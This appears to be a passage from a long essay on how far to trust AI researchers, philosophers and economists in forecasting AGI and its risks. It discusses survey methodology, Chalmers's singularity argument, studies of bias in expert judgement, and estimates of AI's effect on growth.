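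Because 85% of those invited didn't answer, people who already feared AI may have been overrepresented among those who did. Grace and her colleagues paid respondents and revealed little about the survey's content in the invitation, and they found no signs of bias large enough to affect the results much. Only a small share of respondents had thought extensively about the subject, which also suggests that people with strong existing fears didn't dominate the sample. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* raises a different concern, the survey's ties to effective altruism, a movement that has increasingly treated AI as a threat on a par with nuclear weapons. Funders' views can influence which questions a survey asks, but are less likely to influence how thousands of strangers answer them.

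The researchers who ran the survey caution that their respondents are "experts in AI research, not AI forecasting", and may lack both general forecasting skill and knowledge of the non-technical factors that affect AI's course. They still think that familiarity with the technology makes AI researchers some of the best-placed people to offer educated guesses.

Answers to one pair of questions show how rough the guesses are. One group of respondents estimated when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, which is how the survey defines high-level machine intelligence. A different group estimated when machines would be able to do every occupation better and more cheaply. Both groups were told to consider what would be feasible and ignore whether anyone would adopt it. The combined answers gave a 50% chance of "all tasks" by 2047 and of "all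 occupations" by 2116, 69 years later.

An occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks. If machines can do every task, they should be able to do every occupation, so for any year *t*:

P(all occupations by *t*) ≥ P(all tasks by *t*)

The date for occupations should therefore be the same or earlier, but respondents put it most of a human lifetime later. Grace and her colleagues say they don't know why, though they note that only the tasks question told people to assume that science would continue without major disruption. The occupations question followed questions about truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, and one about which job would be among the last to be automated. Thinking about particular jobs may have brought obstacles to mind. The blogger Zvi, in *AI Impacts Survey*, suggests that people may have expected humans to keep AI out of at least one job. That would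 explain the gap, but it would also mean that many respondents ignored the instruction about feasibility.

A smaller change in the question format also changed the predicted dates. Half the respondents gave a probability for each of several years, and the other half gave a year for each of several probabilities. For "all tasks", answers in the first format put a 50% chance 34 years away, and answers in the second put it 17 years away.

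Part of the precision comes from the statistics. Each respondent gave only three pairs of years and probabilities. The researchers fitted a smooth curve to each set of three points and averaged the curves. Adamczewski (2024) explains in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* that both steps involve judgement calls. These matter most for distant dates. People who received fixed years usually had to consider 10, 20 and 50 years ahead, so the values their curves give for 2116, 93 years ahead, are extrapolated from their answers using the formula.

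The surveys can still show whether opinion is changing, if they ask the same question in the same way several times, even though readers can't take 2047 or 2116 as the year AGI will come. Between 2022 and 2023, the date for tasks came forward by 13 years and the date for occupations by 48.

The newest survey, which AI Impacts ran in December 2024 and published in September 2026, shows the same movement. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian press account, says that the researchers wrote to 19,874 addresses, again belonging to people who had published at the six venues, and kept 1,580 respondents after removing those they had invited by mistake.

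| | Grace and colleagues, October 2023 | Portfolio on the survey of December 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Replies | 2,778 (15%) | 2,052 (10%), with 1,580 in the analysis |
| 50% chance of "all tasks" | 2047 | 2042 |
| 50% chance of "all occupations" | 2116 | 2098 |
| Gap | 69 years | 56 years |
| Median chance of human extinction or similarly severe loss of power | 5% | 10% |
| Most optimistic if AI progress is slower | 35% | 34% |
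| Most optimistic if AI progress is faster | 39% | 34% |

The gap between the forecast dates for automating tasks and automating occupations has narrowed, but it is still more than half a century. The median probability given to the worst outcome doubled in fourteen months, yet the share of respondents who would feel most optimistic with slower progress hardly changed. Within that share, support for "much slower" progress rose from 5% to 9%.

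Survey answers about extinction depend less on wording than predicted dates do. Katja Grace argues in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that everyone who finished the 2023 survey answered two of four versions of the question about such outcomes, and that the median was 5% for three versions and 10% for the other. That is a fair defence against the charge that one odd question produced the result. But all four versions asked for a percentage in much the same way. In another study that Grace and her colleagues cite, college graduates gave estimates of existential risk from AI nearly a million times lower when they saw the odds of some rare events beforehand. AI researchers are used to numbers and may be less suggestible, but nobody has tested them this way in these surveys.

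A median also hides how much the answers vary. Hanania notes in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* that the median estimate in the December 2024 survey was 10%, but at least a quarter of the researchers put the danger at 1% or less and at least a quarter put it at 25% or more.

AI researchers do not agree about the present either. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, a Romanian press report, describes a poll of 103 AI researchers by the publication Cybernews in October 2026. About 22% said that AGI already exists, under a definition that requires performing a wide range of intellectual tasks at the level of a well-trained person. Another 52% said that reaching AGI needs a fundamental breakthrough. The poll is small and may not represent the field, but researchers asked when AGI will arrive clearly have very different things in mind.

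Surveys of this kind also largely miss the people with access to unreleased models. According to Portfolio, the AI Impacts researchers think their newest sample contains too few staff from the leading companies, which now publish less at the six venues. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of 272 experts on AI risk, included 9 participants from such companies, about 4% of those who gave their type of organisation. Beyond these surveys, the public has interviews with a few insiders who chose to speak.

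### Do researchers worry more because they know more?

Some researchers who worry about AI think their colleagues would worry too if they read the literature on AI safety. Field (2025) tested part of this idea in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*. He emailed a survey to 1,090 people, most of whom had written machine learning papers, and got 111 responses. He asked how well they knew certain technical terms and whether they agreed with nine statements about AI.

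One of the terms was "instrumental convergence", the idea that systems with very different goals will tend to adopt some of the same intermediate ones, such as staying switched on. Only 21% knew it well or fairly well, and 63% had at most heard of it. The people who knew the safety terms least were also the least concerned. Of those familiar with "scalable oversight", meaning ways to supervise AI systems more capable than their supervisors, 15% agreed that we can always just turn off AIs that behave badly, compared with 41% of the rest.

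Field suggests that scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity with safety research than from disagreement with it. If so, concern is a sign of expertise, and an outsider should give more weight to the worried researchers. But worried researchers would also be more familiar with the research if their existing worry had led them to read it and learn its vocabulary.

Field's sample makes this second explanation quite plausible. About 9% of his respondents, roughly ten people, were safety researchers, and most of them had taken part in a Cambridge fellowship on AI risk that also funded the survey. People rarely apply for such a fellowship unless they are already worried about the risk. On a five-point scale, the safety researchers' average agreement that catastrophic risks are overstated was 1.57, against 3.27 for academics and 3.57 for people in industry. A small group that knows all the terms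 and differs this much from the others can produce much of a correlation by itself. The correlation between knowing the term "instrumental convergence" and agreeing that risks are overstated was weak anyway, at −0.23, so familiarity accounts for about 5% of the variation in answers. A correlation among the academics alone would be a better test.

Field ran one experiment that bears on cause and effect, giving each respondent one of four short readings at random. Three were warnings about advanced technology, including a passage by Russell, and the fourth was an ordinary news article about AI that didn't mention AGI or extinction. If ignorance were the main reason researchers were calm, the warnings should have alarmed them. Concern rose slightly after the readings, but not by enough to show an effect, and the warnings raised it about as little as the news article did.

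This is modest evidence against the simplest version of the first explanation. The readings took less than five minutes, which is too little time to become an expert, and only 87 people got past them to the last part of the survey. A year of study might change minds even if reading a page does not. To find out, someone would have to follow researchers from before they encountered the arguments, ideally with a comparison group that studied something else.

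The AI Impacts data have the same ambiguity on a larger scale. Respondents who had thought more about AI risk gave higher probabilities of extremely bad outcomes, but people may think more about a danger because they already believe in it. A third factor, such as how someone reasons about AI, may also explain both. Field borrows a distinction between an engineering approach, which reasons from existing systems, and a philosophical one, which considers the limits of very advanced systems. Someone who takes the philosophical approach might find safety papers both more interesting and more convincing. In Field's survey, the most concerned respondents were slightly less familiar with standard machine learning, so neither group simply knew more than the other.

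### Hinton and the radiologists

In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton told a conference in Toronto that people should stop training radiologists. He said it was completely obvious that deep learning would do better than radiologists within five years, though he allowed that it might take ten, which would be late 2026.

Hinton had combined a technical forecast, that neural networks would read medical images better than radiologists, with a forecast about the labour market, that hospitals would soon need no new radiologists.

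The technical forecast was too early but not foolish. Deena Mousa, writing in the magazine Works in Progress in September 2025, counted more than 700 radiology systems that the US Food and Drug Administration had cleared for use. In Sweden, Kristina Lång and colleagues ran a trial of breast cancer screening with more than 100,000 women. In one half of the trial, two radiologists read each scan, as usual. In the other half, software rated each scan, one radiologist read it, and a second read it only if the rating was high. Radiologists using the software found 29% more cancers with 44% fewer readings. But a radiologist still read every scan, so the trial doesn't show that the software could replace radiologists entirely.

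The labour-market forecast was wrong. Mousa reported that American training programmes in diagnostic radiology offered a record 1,208 places in 2025, 4% more than the year before. Vacancy rates were at an all-time high, and the average radiologist earned about $520,000, roughly 48% more than in 2015.

Several things kept the software from replacing radiologists. Most of the cleared systems look for one condition or a few, while a radiologist has to notice anything abnormal in the image. Reading images also took up only 36% of radiologists' time in one study that Mousa cites, with the rest going to things like talking to patients and other doctors, supervising scans and teaching. Regulators and insurers have been reluctant to let software issue a diagnosis without a doctor. And when reading a scan becomes quicker and cheaper, doctors tend to order more scans. Hinton's skill with neural networks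 gave him no special insight into these obstacles, except perhaps the narrow range of conditions each system could detect.

Hinton told the New York Times in 2025 that he had spoken too broadly. He had meant only image analysis, he said, and had been wrong about the timing but not the direction. He may turn out to be right about the direction, since demand for radiologists is not guaranteed to keep rising as the systems improve. But a medical student who took his advice in 2016 would have missed a decade of rising pay.

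Reading a scan is only one task within a radiologist's occupation. Some AI Impacts survey respondents who predicted that "all occupations" would not be automatable until the next century may have had cases like this in mind, although the question asked them to set adoption aside.

Critics of Hinton's warnings about AGI now cite his failed forecast that AI would replace radiologists. One wrong forecast is little evidence of how often he is wrong, but it is a good reason to discount his views on how fast employers will replace people. It is a much weaker reason to discount his views on whether engineers will be able to control a system more intelligent than they are, because that doesn't depend on how hospitals hire. His estimate of the chance that AI wipes out humanity requires both technical judgement and judgement about institutions, since it depends partly on whether companies and governments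 will stop in time.

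## What can philosophers judge that AI researchers cannot?

To forecast how AGI is likely to turn out, someone who understands both neural networks and institutions must still decide what "intelligence" means in the forecast, check whether a long argument holds together, and judge which outcomes would be good. Philosophers can claim an advantage over AI researchers in each of these tasks. These claims are separate, because a philosopher who is very good at finding gaps in arguments may be no better than anyone else at judging what sort of future people should want.

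### Clarifying concepts

At the 2016 conference in Phoenix where Bostrom spoke, Max Tegmark asked a panel of researchers whether they would want an AI assistant to be conscious, other things being equal, and whether they would want it to be able to feel pain. Conitzer, who was on the panel, recalls that nobody took up the question about consciousness. Some people in the room argued that pain could help an AI learn to avoid bad actions, but nobody mentioned the large philosophical literature on the subject.

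The answer about pain confuses feeling pain with receiving a signal to avoid an action. A programmer can easily give a system such a signal, but it doesn't follow that the system feels anything. Someone trained in philosophy would probably have pointed this out at once. Conitzer says that AI courses, including his own, spend a little time on such puzzles and then move on to technical material. He also doubts Bostrom's suggestion that philosophers could postpone some of their eternal questions until after the transition to superintelligence, because it isn't clear that anyone can manage the transition without answering them.

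Clarifying a concept can also show that a dispute doesn't matter for a particular purpose. In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) measures intelligence purely by what a system does. A machine that behaved as if it were superintelligent would transform the world whether or not it was conscious, so a forecaster can leave consciousness aside. Consciousness would still matter to someone judging whether the result was good, especially if such machines had replaced people. Chalmers also assumes that advanced systems will have goals and preferences, but warns that this may be a kind of anthropomorphism.

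### Chalmers's argument for superintelligence

In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good argued that we should expect an intelligence explosion. To examine whether there is good reason to expect one, Chalmers wrote the argument out as premises and a conclusion, so that anyone who rejects the conclusion has to say which premise is false.

He defines AI as artificial intelligence at least as intelligent as an average human, and AI+ as more intelligent than the most intelligent human. AI++, or superintelligence, is at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. The argument then runs:

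1. There will be AI before long.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.
4. Therefore, there will be AI++ before too long.

"Before long" means within centuries and "soon after" means within decades. Every line includes the qualification "absent defeaters", where a defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems, human or artificial, from using their ability to create other intelligent systems. A nuclear war or a decision not to build AI could be a defeater.

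Chalmers gives two reasons for expecting AI. First, the brain appears to be a machine, so people should eventually be able to emulate it. Second, evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so people, who have foresight, should be able to do it faster. He expects AI+ to follow because most ways of making AI would be easy to improve, as most software is. Copying brains is an exception, since beyond a certain point a more accurate copy of a brain is no more intelligent.

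The step to AI++ depends on what Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis, that increases in intelligence always lead to proportionate increases in the ability to design intelligent systems. Suppose that each generation of machines is 10% more intelligent than the one before, starting from the human level. After *n* generations intelligence has grown by a factor of 1.1ⁿ, which passes 100 at the 49th generation. But Chalmers admits that returns might diminish, so that a gain of 10% leads to one of 5%, then 2.5%, and so on. If the gains keep halving, the total is

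1.1 × 1.05 × 1.025 × … ≈ 1.21

and intelligence levels off about 21% above where it started, however many generations follow. A philosopher can show that the whole argument depends on which of these patterns holds, but not which one does.

| Step | What a philosopher can check | What needs other evidence |
|---|---|---|
| AI before long | Whether doubts about machine consciousness count against AI defined by behaviour | Whether the brain is mechanical, and whether anyone can emulate it or find another route |
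| From AI to AI+ | Whether some methods, such as copying brains, would fail to lead any further | Whether the method that first works is easy to improve |
| From AI+ to AI++ | Whether the conclusion follows, and on what scale of intelligence | Whether gains shrink from one generation to the next |
| No defeaters | Whether the qualification is so broad that it makes the conclusion trivial | War, regulation, shortages, and what people and machines choose to do |

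Chalmers thought that if anything stopped the development of AI, it would most likely be people or machines choosing not to continue. Cadets and staff at the West Point military academy, with whom he discussed this, agreed that the US government would not try to prevent AI, because a foreign power would then probably build it first. Their opinion is relevant, but it comes from knowledge of strategy, in which philosophers have no special expertise. Philosophers also have no special expertise in predicting when AI will arrive. Chalmers said that he would be surprised by human-level AI within three decades and put the chance of it before 2100 at somewhat over one half. He based these estimates on the history of AI and his sense of what neuroscientists thought, as any well-read outsider might.

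In a 2009 post on the blog Rationally Speaking, one philosopher complained that Chalmers had refused to define AI, AI+ or AI++ in a talk presenting the argument. The published article defines them, but its definitions assume that intelligence is a single thing that one can compare across very different systems. Chalmers answers that the argument can do without this notion of intelligence. It only needs some ability, perhaps programming, that people can build into machines to a higher degree than they have it themselves, and that makes its possessors proportionately better at creating systems with more of it. Whether machines that became vastly better at programming would also become better at science, or wiser, is a separate question for experiment.

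AI researchers in Phoenix complained that Bostrom had no data, and the same complaint applies to Chalmers. Even a valid argument can produce a precise but badly wrong forecast if one of its premises is false. Chalmers quotes a 1996 example by Eliezer Yudkowsky, who later became a leading voice on the dangers of AI. If computing speed doubles with every two years of designers' work, and the designers are computers, the first doubling takes two years, the next one year, the next six months, and so on. The series adds up to four years, after which speed is infinite. The arithmetic is correct, but the laws of physics rule out the premise that the doubling goes on forever. Also in 1996, Yudkowsky predicted a singularity by 2021, based partly on hardware trends. He later abandoned that estimate.

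The reply is that nobody has data on superintelligence, and people will go on arguing about it anyway. With the premises written out, they at least know what to look for. The proportionality thesis, for example, suggests an experiment of the kind Dietterich asked for. An AI company could measure whether each new model speeds up work on its successor by as much as the previous model did.

### Philosophers' disagreements

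Chalmers had to answer several other philosophers to defend his first premise. John Lucas and Roger Penrose, a mathematical physicist, had argued that human thought goes beyond what any computer can do, and Dreyfus had argued that it does not consist in following rules. John Searle and Ned Block had argued that a machine could behave exactly like a person and still have no mind. Chalmers thinks they are all wrong. A journal symposium on his article drew 26 contributions, which he answered in *The Singularity: A Reply*.

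Disagreement is normal in philosophy. In 2020 David Bourget and David Chalmers ran the PhilPapers Survey, which asked professional philosophers for their views on a hundred questions. One was about Searle's "Chinese room", in which a man who knows no Chinese follows a manual so good that people outside take him for a Chinese speaker. About two thirds accepted or leaned towards the view that the room does not understand Chinese, and about 18% took the opposite view. About 39% thought that some future AI systems would be conscious. About 54% said that replacing someone's brain with a digital emulation would kill the person, and about 27% said the person would survive.

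Some of these disagreements don't affect forecasts. People who disagree about the Chinese room, for example, can still agree about what it will do. But if future generations moved into digital form, some philosophers would consider it survival and others mass death. Laboratory results seem unlikely to settle that question, so AI researchers are no better placed to answer it. If one philosopher answers it confidently, another with equally good training would probably disagree. Asking both is still useful, because each can explain what the other has to assume.

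### Experiments on philosophers' judgement

Philosophers often test a moral theory against people's verdicts on imagined cases, so they may go wrong if those verdicts change for irrelevant reasons. Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012) found in *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?* that the order of the cases changed philosophers' moral judgements about as much as other people's. In a second study, *Philosophers’ Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection*, they looked for a kind of expertise that would reduce this effect.

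They recruited 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects. Everyone read two versions of the "trolley problem" in random order. In one, called Switch, a runaway boxcar will kill five people unless someone diverts it onto a sidetrack, where it will kill one. In the other, someone saves the five by putting a person in the boxcar's path, either by pushing them or by opening a trapdoor. Participants rated each action from 1 (extremely morally good) to 7 (extremely morally bad). Before answering, half of them had to wait 15 seconds and consider arguments on both sides and different ways of describing the case.

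On average, participants rated Switch 3.2 (slightly good) when they read it first and 4.2 (slightly bad) when they read it second. Philosophers shifted about as much as other participants. The instruction to reflect roughly doubled the time people took but did not reduce the effect. Philosophers who called themselves experts on the trolley problem, or who said they already had a stable opinion about it, were no less affected by the order. Among philosophy professors specialising in ethics, 26% gave both cases the same rating when Switch came first and 56% when it came second. This shift was larger than among other philosophers, but there were only 99 specialists and the difference could be due to chance.

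Wording mattered even more. Participants also chose between a safe and a risky response to a disaster, such as a disease expected to kill 800 people. The safe response would save 200 for certain, and the risky one had a one-in-four chance of saving everybody. When the description gave the number of people who would "be saved", 32% of philosophers chose the risky response. When it described the same outcomes by the number who would "die", 79% did. The figures for other academics were 43% and 83%. People who argue about AGI face similar choices of wording, since a 10% chance of extinction can also be described as a 90% chance of survival.

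Later research has confirmed order effects, according to Daily Nous' *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments*. Philosophers' personalities may also influence their views. In *Persistent bias in expert judgments about free will and moral responsibility*, Schulz, Cokely and Feltz (2011) found a link between personality and opinion even among experts on free will. Somewhat similarly, Hinton has said that his worries about AI are partly due to his mood.

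In *How not to test for philosophical expertise*, Rini replies to the early experiments by distinguishing between having better intuitions and making better use of them. A philosopher might have the same unsteady first reactions as everyone else but know which ones to discard. She cites John Rawls, who in 1951 wanted moral theory to rest on "considered judgments" that are confident, stable over time and attentive to the facts of the case. She also objects that philosophers already know the trolley problem, so their task differs from that of someone meeting it for the first time.

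The second study counts against part of this reply, because philosophers who reported a stable opinion did not shift less than the others. The results on general principles are less clear. In 2012, 62% of philosophers who had read Switch first agreed that killing someone as a means of saving others is worse than doing so as a side effect, compared with 46% of those who had read it second. In the later study the figures were 59% and 62%, so the effect had disappeared. But whether the case involved a push or a trapdoor, another irrelevant detail, did influence whether philosophers endorsed a different principle.

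None of these experiments tested what philosophers spend most of their time doing, working on an argument for months or years while colleagues look for mistakes in it. There is some evidence that they are good at this. Schwitzgebel and Cushman cite a study in which philosophers did better than others on maths problems whose obvious answer is wrong, and another in which philosophy graduate students were much better than schoolteachers and others at evaluating arguments and evidence. Training may not be the reason, since people who are already good at reasoning may be more likely to choose philosophy. Either way, it makes sense to rely on philosophers more for criticism than for verdicts, because other people can see a flaw for themselves once a philosopher has pointed it out, but have to take a verdict on trust.

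### Are there moral experts?

Peter Singer argued in 1972 that a moral philosopher can be a moral expert. Working out what one ought to do is often hard because it takes information and careful argument. In a passage that Rini quotes, Singer described the expert as someone who is "familiar with moral concepts and with moral arguments" and has plenty of time to think. He reasoned that such a person should reach sound conclusions more often than someone with neither the training nor the time.

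Philosophers can plausibly judge some questions about AGI that AI researchers cannot. Chalmers considers a future in which nonhuman systems replace humans entirely. He thinks this would plausibly be bad from our point of view, but that someone who ties the value of a life to its intelligence and complexity could call it good overall. Moravec, the roboticist who welcomed machines as humanity's heirs, was making this sort of judgement, and knowing how to build robots did not help him make it. A moral philosopher could at least ask whether he would accept that a brilliant person's life is worth more than an ordinary person's, which seems to follow.

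The philosopher Alison Hills gives a well-known argument against deferring to moral experts. She imagines a woman who believes that eating meat is wrong only because a reliable friend told her so. The woman may even know that it is wrong, but she doesn't understand why, so she can't explain the judgement to anyone else or work out what it implies for a new case. Hills thinks people should aim for this understanding when they think about morality, and nobody can get it just by taking someone's word.

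One reply is that a government deciding whether to allow AGI should care more about getting the answer right than about how well its ministers understand morality. That would be a good reason to defer if the government could identify the experts. But moral philosophers belong to rival schools that disagree about fundamentals, and no school has a track record. Officials also have to justify the decision to the public and apply it to situations nobody foresaw, so they need the reasons as well as the answer. Singer's expert could still be a valuable adviser. Chalmers does not try to settle whether an intelligence explosion would be good or bad.

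### What podcast guests disagree about

If people who disagree about AI risk mostly disagree about values, ethicists should be central to the debate. In *Why They Disagree*, Truong, Puranam and Koçak (2025) tested whether the disagreement is mostly about values, using Lex Fridman's podcast interviews with scientists, executives and writers. The September 2026 revision of the study covers 491 episodes and 1,943 conclusions that guests reached about the risks and effects of AI.

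Two language models separately broke each guest's reasoning into premises, and a third compared their work and produced a final version. The models labelled each premise as a statement about the present or past, a forecast, a claim about causes, a definition or a value judgement. The researchers then compared optimistic and pessimistic arguments on the same topic to find where they differed. To check the extraction, two doctoral students reviewed 200 arguments, and both accepted 196 of them without reservation.

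Guests who disagreed about extinction risk differed mainly over causes and forecasts, especially whether the designers of a complex system can anticipate what it will do. Those who disagreed about jobs differed over whether past technological change is a good guide to AI. Moral disagreement played little part in either debate. Disagreements about morality and definitions mattered more in a third debate, on AI and human relationships, which the researchers added in the revised version.

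One example is LeCun's case against extinction. He argued that AGI will arrive gradually, that intelligence does not bring a desire to dominate, and that engineers made jet engines safe through decades of small improvements. The models identified twelve premises in his argument, none of them a value judgement.

Philosophers of science study when past cases are a good guide to a new one, so they might help judge whether AI resembles jet engines in the ways that matter. Ethicists have little to add to that comparison. Engineers learned from jet crashes that left most of the world unharmed, but they might not get that chance after an accident with a superintelligence. A philosopher could also point out that a system with no desire to dominate might still seek power because power is useful for many goals, an idea known as instrumental convergence. Technical researchers would have to find out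 whether real systems do this.

There are good reasons not to conclude that values hardly matter. Fridman chose the guests, and in the first version of the study about 88% of them were men, while academics and technology executives made up more than 60% of those who discussed AI risk. People who feel the effects of AI without building or studying it may disagree about other things. The researchers analysed what guests said, which may not be what convinced them. Truong and colleagues also mention earlier research in which language models identified the sources of conflicts nearly as well as people did, but too often attributed them to disagreements about causes. The same error here would push the results towards the study's main finding.

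The topic also limits how much moral disagreement could appear. Almost everyone thinks human extinction would be bad, so a debate about whether it will happen is bound to be mostly about facts. Values would matter much more if people agreed on the facts. If everyone put the chance of extinction from AGI at 5% and also expected AGI to cure most diseases, they would still have to decide whether to build it, how to weigh people alive today against later generations, and whether some people may impose the risk on others who never accepted it.

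## What do economists, historians and sociologists add?

People who agree about what AGI could do and which outcomes would be good can still disagree about what will happen. A system that can do any office job has no effect on wages until employers use it, and employers may be as slow to adopt it as the hospitals that Hinton misjudged. Ownership of the machines determines who gets the income, and a government can change that.

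Economists, historians and sociologists study markets, institutions and how quickly people adopt new technology, which most AI researchers do not. But all their evidence comes from existing technologies.

### Hanson's case for asking economists

Robin Hanson is an economist who also spent nine years as a research programmer at Lockheed and NASA, according to his George Mason University profile, *Robin D. Hanson*. He argued in *The economics of brain emulations* (2009) that technologists may foresee a particular technology in some detail but then predict its social effects from amateur intuitions about the social world. This makes it hard for them to tell which technologies will matter most.

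In a blog post, *Teaching Ignorance*, Hanson adds that computer scientists, philosophers and futurists usually don't realise there are experts they could ask. People who hear the word "voltage" realise that they don't know physics, but they don't notice that they don't know economics, because everybody has intuitions about how people behave.

Hanson's targets included Martin Ford, a software executive who argued in 2009 that automation would wreck the economy because workers without wages could not buy what the machines made. Hanson accepted Ford's assumption about the technology but disputed the economics. Income that stops going to workers goes to the owners of the machines, and firms can produce for them instead. This might be terrible for people who own nothing, but it would not make production collapse. Ford answered that mass layoffs would cut spending and lead to mortgage defaults.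 He had a point about the short run, since production falls in recessions, but he had not shown that the decline would be permanent.

Hanson wanted economists and technologists to defer to each other's expertise. Econlib (2009) quotes him as saying that economists should "listen more to techies on what techs will be feasible at what costs". His fellow economist Arnold Kling refused. Kling had read several books on AI, had found a pattern of errors in the inventor Ray Kurzweil's predictions, and thought AI experts knew less than they believed. Hanson asked whether Kling deferred on any subject to people who had studied it more. Kling said he did on many, but not where the experts themselves seemed ignorant. He doubted AI partly because researchers were trying to design intelligence from the top down, when most human knowledge is tacit. That reason no longer applies, because the systems that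 later succeeded learn from examples.

Hanson did not always side with the technologists either. *Robin Hanson on the futurist focus on AI* (Bergal, 2019) reports that he thought human-level AI was at least a century away, when AI researchers were estimating about 50 years. The researchers have since shortened their estimates. By Hanson's own principle, a listener in 2019 should have relied on the researchers for the date and on him for what would follow.

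Hanson's book *The Age of Em* (2016) assumes that people learn to copy human brains into computers, and uses standard social science to work out what the society of copies would be like. A reviewer for Econlib (2016) objected that the whole analysis depends on which people get copied, and that no standard academic theory covers that. The reviewer thought at least 90% of Hanson's details would be wrong if owners copied the most robot-like people and treated them as slaves.

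Hanson defends such forecasts by citing past successes. In 1900 the engineer John Watkins foresaw many basic features of life a century later, and members of a hypertext project that Hanson joined in 1984 anticipated much of the World Wide Web. *Book Review* (2016), on the blog Slate Star Codex, replies that Hanson overstates his case, because his forecasters other than Watkins looked only 10 to 30 years ahead. Watkins may also be a rare success among many forgotten failures.

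### The assumptions behind the dispute

Fisher and Severini make a different case for widening the group of experts. They divide the people in the debate into "transformationalists", who expect AGI to change society profoundly, and "skeptics". Strong transformationalists such as Kurzweil consider the change inevitable, and weak ones such as Bostrom consider it likely. Weak skeptics make long-term predictions about technology, but less dramatic ones. Strong skeptics think such predictions mean little or should not be a priority.

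Fisher and Severini argue that everyone in this debate has to take a position on three matters, and that science cannot prove any of them:

- whether a non-biological intelligence is possible, and whether people could recognise it
- how long a stretch of time a prediction about technology can sensibly cover
- whether innovation will speed up, continue at its present rate or slow down

Economists, historians and sociologists give examples of how forecasts based on extending a curve can fail. In 1909 the historian Henry Adams extrapolated from the growth of coal extraction, assuming that the trend had no limit, and predicted that progress would become "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest. In 2005 the forecaster Theodore Modis fitted an S-curve, which rises steeply and then levels off, to internet adoption and expected it to settle at around 72%. In the United States it is now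 about 92%.

Surveys of experts can have the same problem. Bostrom rejected Kurzweil's arguments and relied on polls of experts for his dates. Fisher and Severini point out that about 68% of the respondents came from the pollsters' own conferences, and they suspect that many got their expectations from Kurzweil's movement. If so, the polls included the assumption Bostrom had tried to avoid.

Fisher and Severini describe three possible futures, which depend on how fast innovations grow compared with bottlenecks. A bottleneck is an obstacle in one part of the economy that holds back everything relying on it. In "stagnation", bottlenecks grow faster than innovations, so each advance takes more time and effort. In the "steady state", the two grow at the same rate. In the "singularity", innovations grow faster, and each one makes the next easier.

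A simple equation shows how the three futures differ. Let *A* be the level of technology, with *A* = 1 today, and suppose it is now growing at 2% a year:

growth rate of *A* = 2% × *A*^ε

If ε is negative, progress gets harder as technology advances. If it is zero, growth stays at 2%. If it is positive, growth speeds up as technology advances. The table shows the level of technology, with its growth rate in brackets, for three illustrative values of ε.

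| Years from now | Stagnation (ε = −0.5) | Steady state (ε = 0) | Singularity (ε = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 1.6 (1.6%) | 1.6 (2%) | 1.8 (2.7%) |
| 50 | 2.3 (1.3%) | 2.7 (2%) | 4 (4%) |
| 90 | 3.6 (1.1%) | 6.0 (2%) | 100 (20%) |
| 100 | 4 (1%) | 7.4 (2%) | infinite |

No real quantity can become infinite, so the projection in the last column must fail before year 100. But the columns are close together for the first 25 years, and a war or a recession could easily hide the difference, so someone living through those years could not tell from growth figures alone which column growth would follow.

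Fisher and Severini want philosophers of history, science and technology, epistemologists and political theorists to join the debate. A philosopher of history can ask why anyone should expect a past trend to continue, and an epistemologist can ask how much confidence the trend justifies. Political theorists could examine how a forecast of AGI helps bring it about. If companies and governments believe that AGI is inevitable, they will race to build it first. Fisher and Severini think that if AGI did become inevitable, this belief would be a large part of the reason.

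A careful reader might not accept their whole argument, because it requires transformationalists to assume too much. They claim that anyone who expects AGI soon must believe that technology will keep progressing exponentially, but steady progress could also produce AGI. If these matters "may never be fully answerable", as they write, scholars who study them can identify a forecast's assumptions without being able to offer a better forecast.

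They also blame universities for the state of the debate. They say the disciplines best placed to discuss long-term technological change have often been dismissive of it, especially when the questions came from the technology industry, so the discussion went on without the rigour of academic publication. Others agree. *Robin Hanson, The Age of Em [Review]* (2016) observes that universities have departments of history but none of the future, though it gives a good reason for this, which is that all the evidence about how societies behave lies in the past. *Sci-fi economics* criticises economists for preferring to analyse what has happened, when students choosing a subject and governments choosing a policy need to know what will happen. Ferguson (2026), in *Those Who Most Need to Understand AI Don’t Get It*, accuses mainstream economists of tunnel vision and young technologists of too much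 optimism.

### From 0.07% a year to explosive growth

Economists who do study AI disagree enormously about its effect on growth. Daron Acemoglu, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in economics, made one of the lowest estimates. He deliberately looked no more than ten years ahead and built the figure up in steps:

1. About 20% of the work in the US economy consists of tasks that AI could affect.
2. Using AI would be profitable within ten years for about 23% of those tasks. Acemoglu took this share from a study of computer vision.
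3. Where firms do use AI, they save about 27% of labour costs, the average from experiments with present tools.
4. Labour makes up about 57% of the cost of such tasks, and the rest of the cost does not fall.

Multiplying the four gives the gain in total factor productivity, which is the output an economy gets from a given amount of labour and capital:

0.20 × 0.23 × 0.27 × 0.57 ≈ 0.007

That is 0.7% over the decade, or about 0.07% a year. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) compares it with other estimates. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel also started from the tasks that AI can perform, but made different assumptions about adoption and profitability. They got 0.5 to 1.3 percentage points a year, and the upper figure is almost twenty times Acemoglu's.

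No change to the first two steps could turn his estimate into explosive growth. If AI affected every task and were profitable to use in all of them, the gain would be 0.27 × 0.57, or about 15% over ten years, which is roughly 1.4% a year. The gains would then stop, because each task gets cheaper only once.

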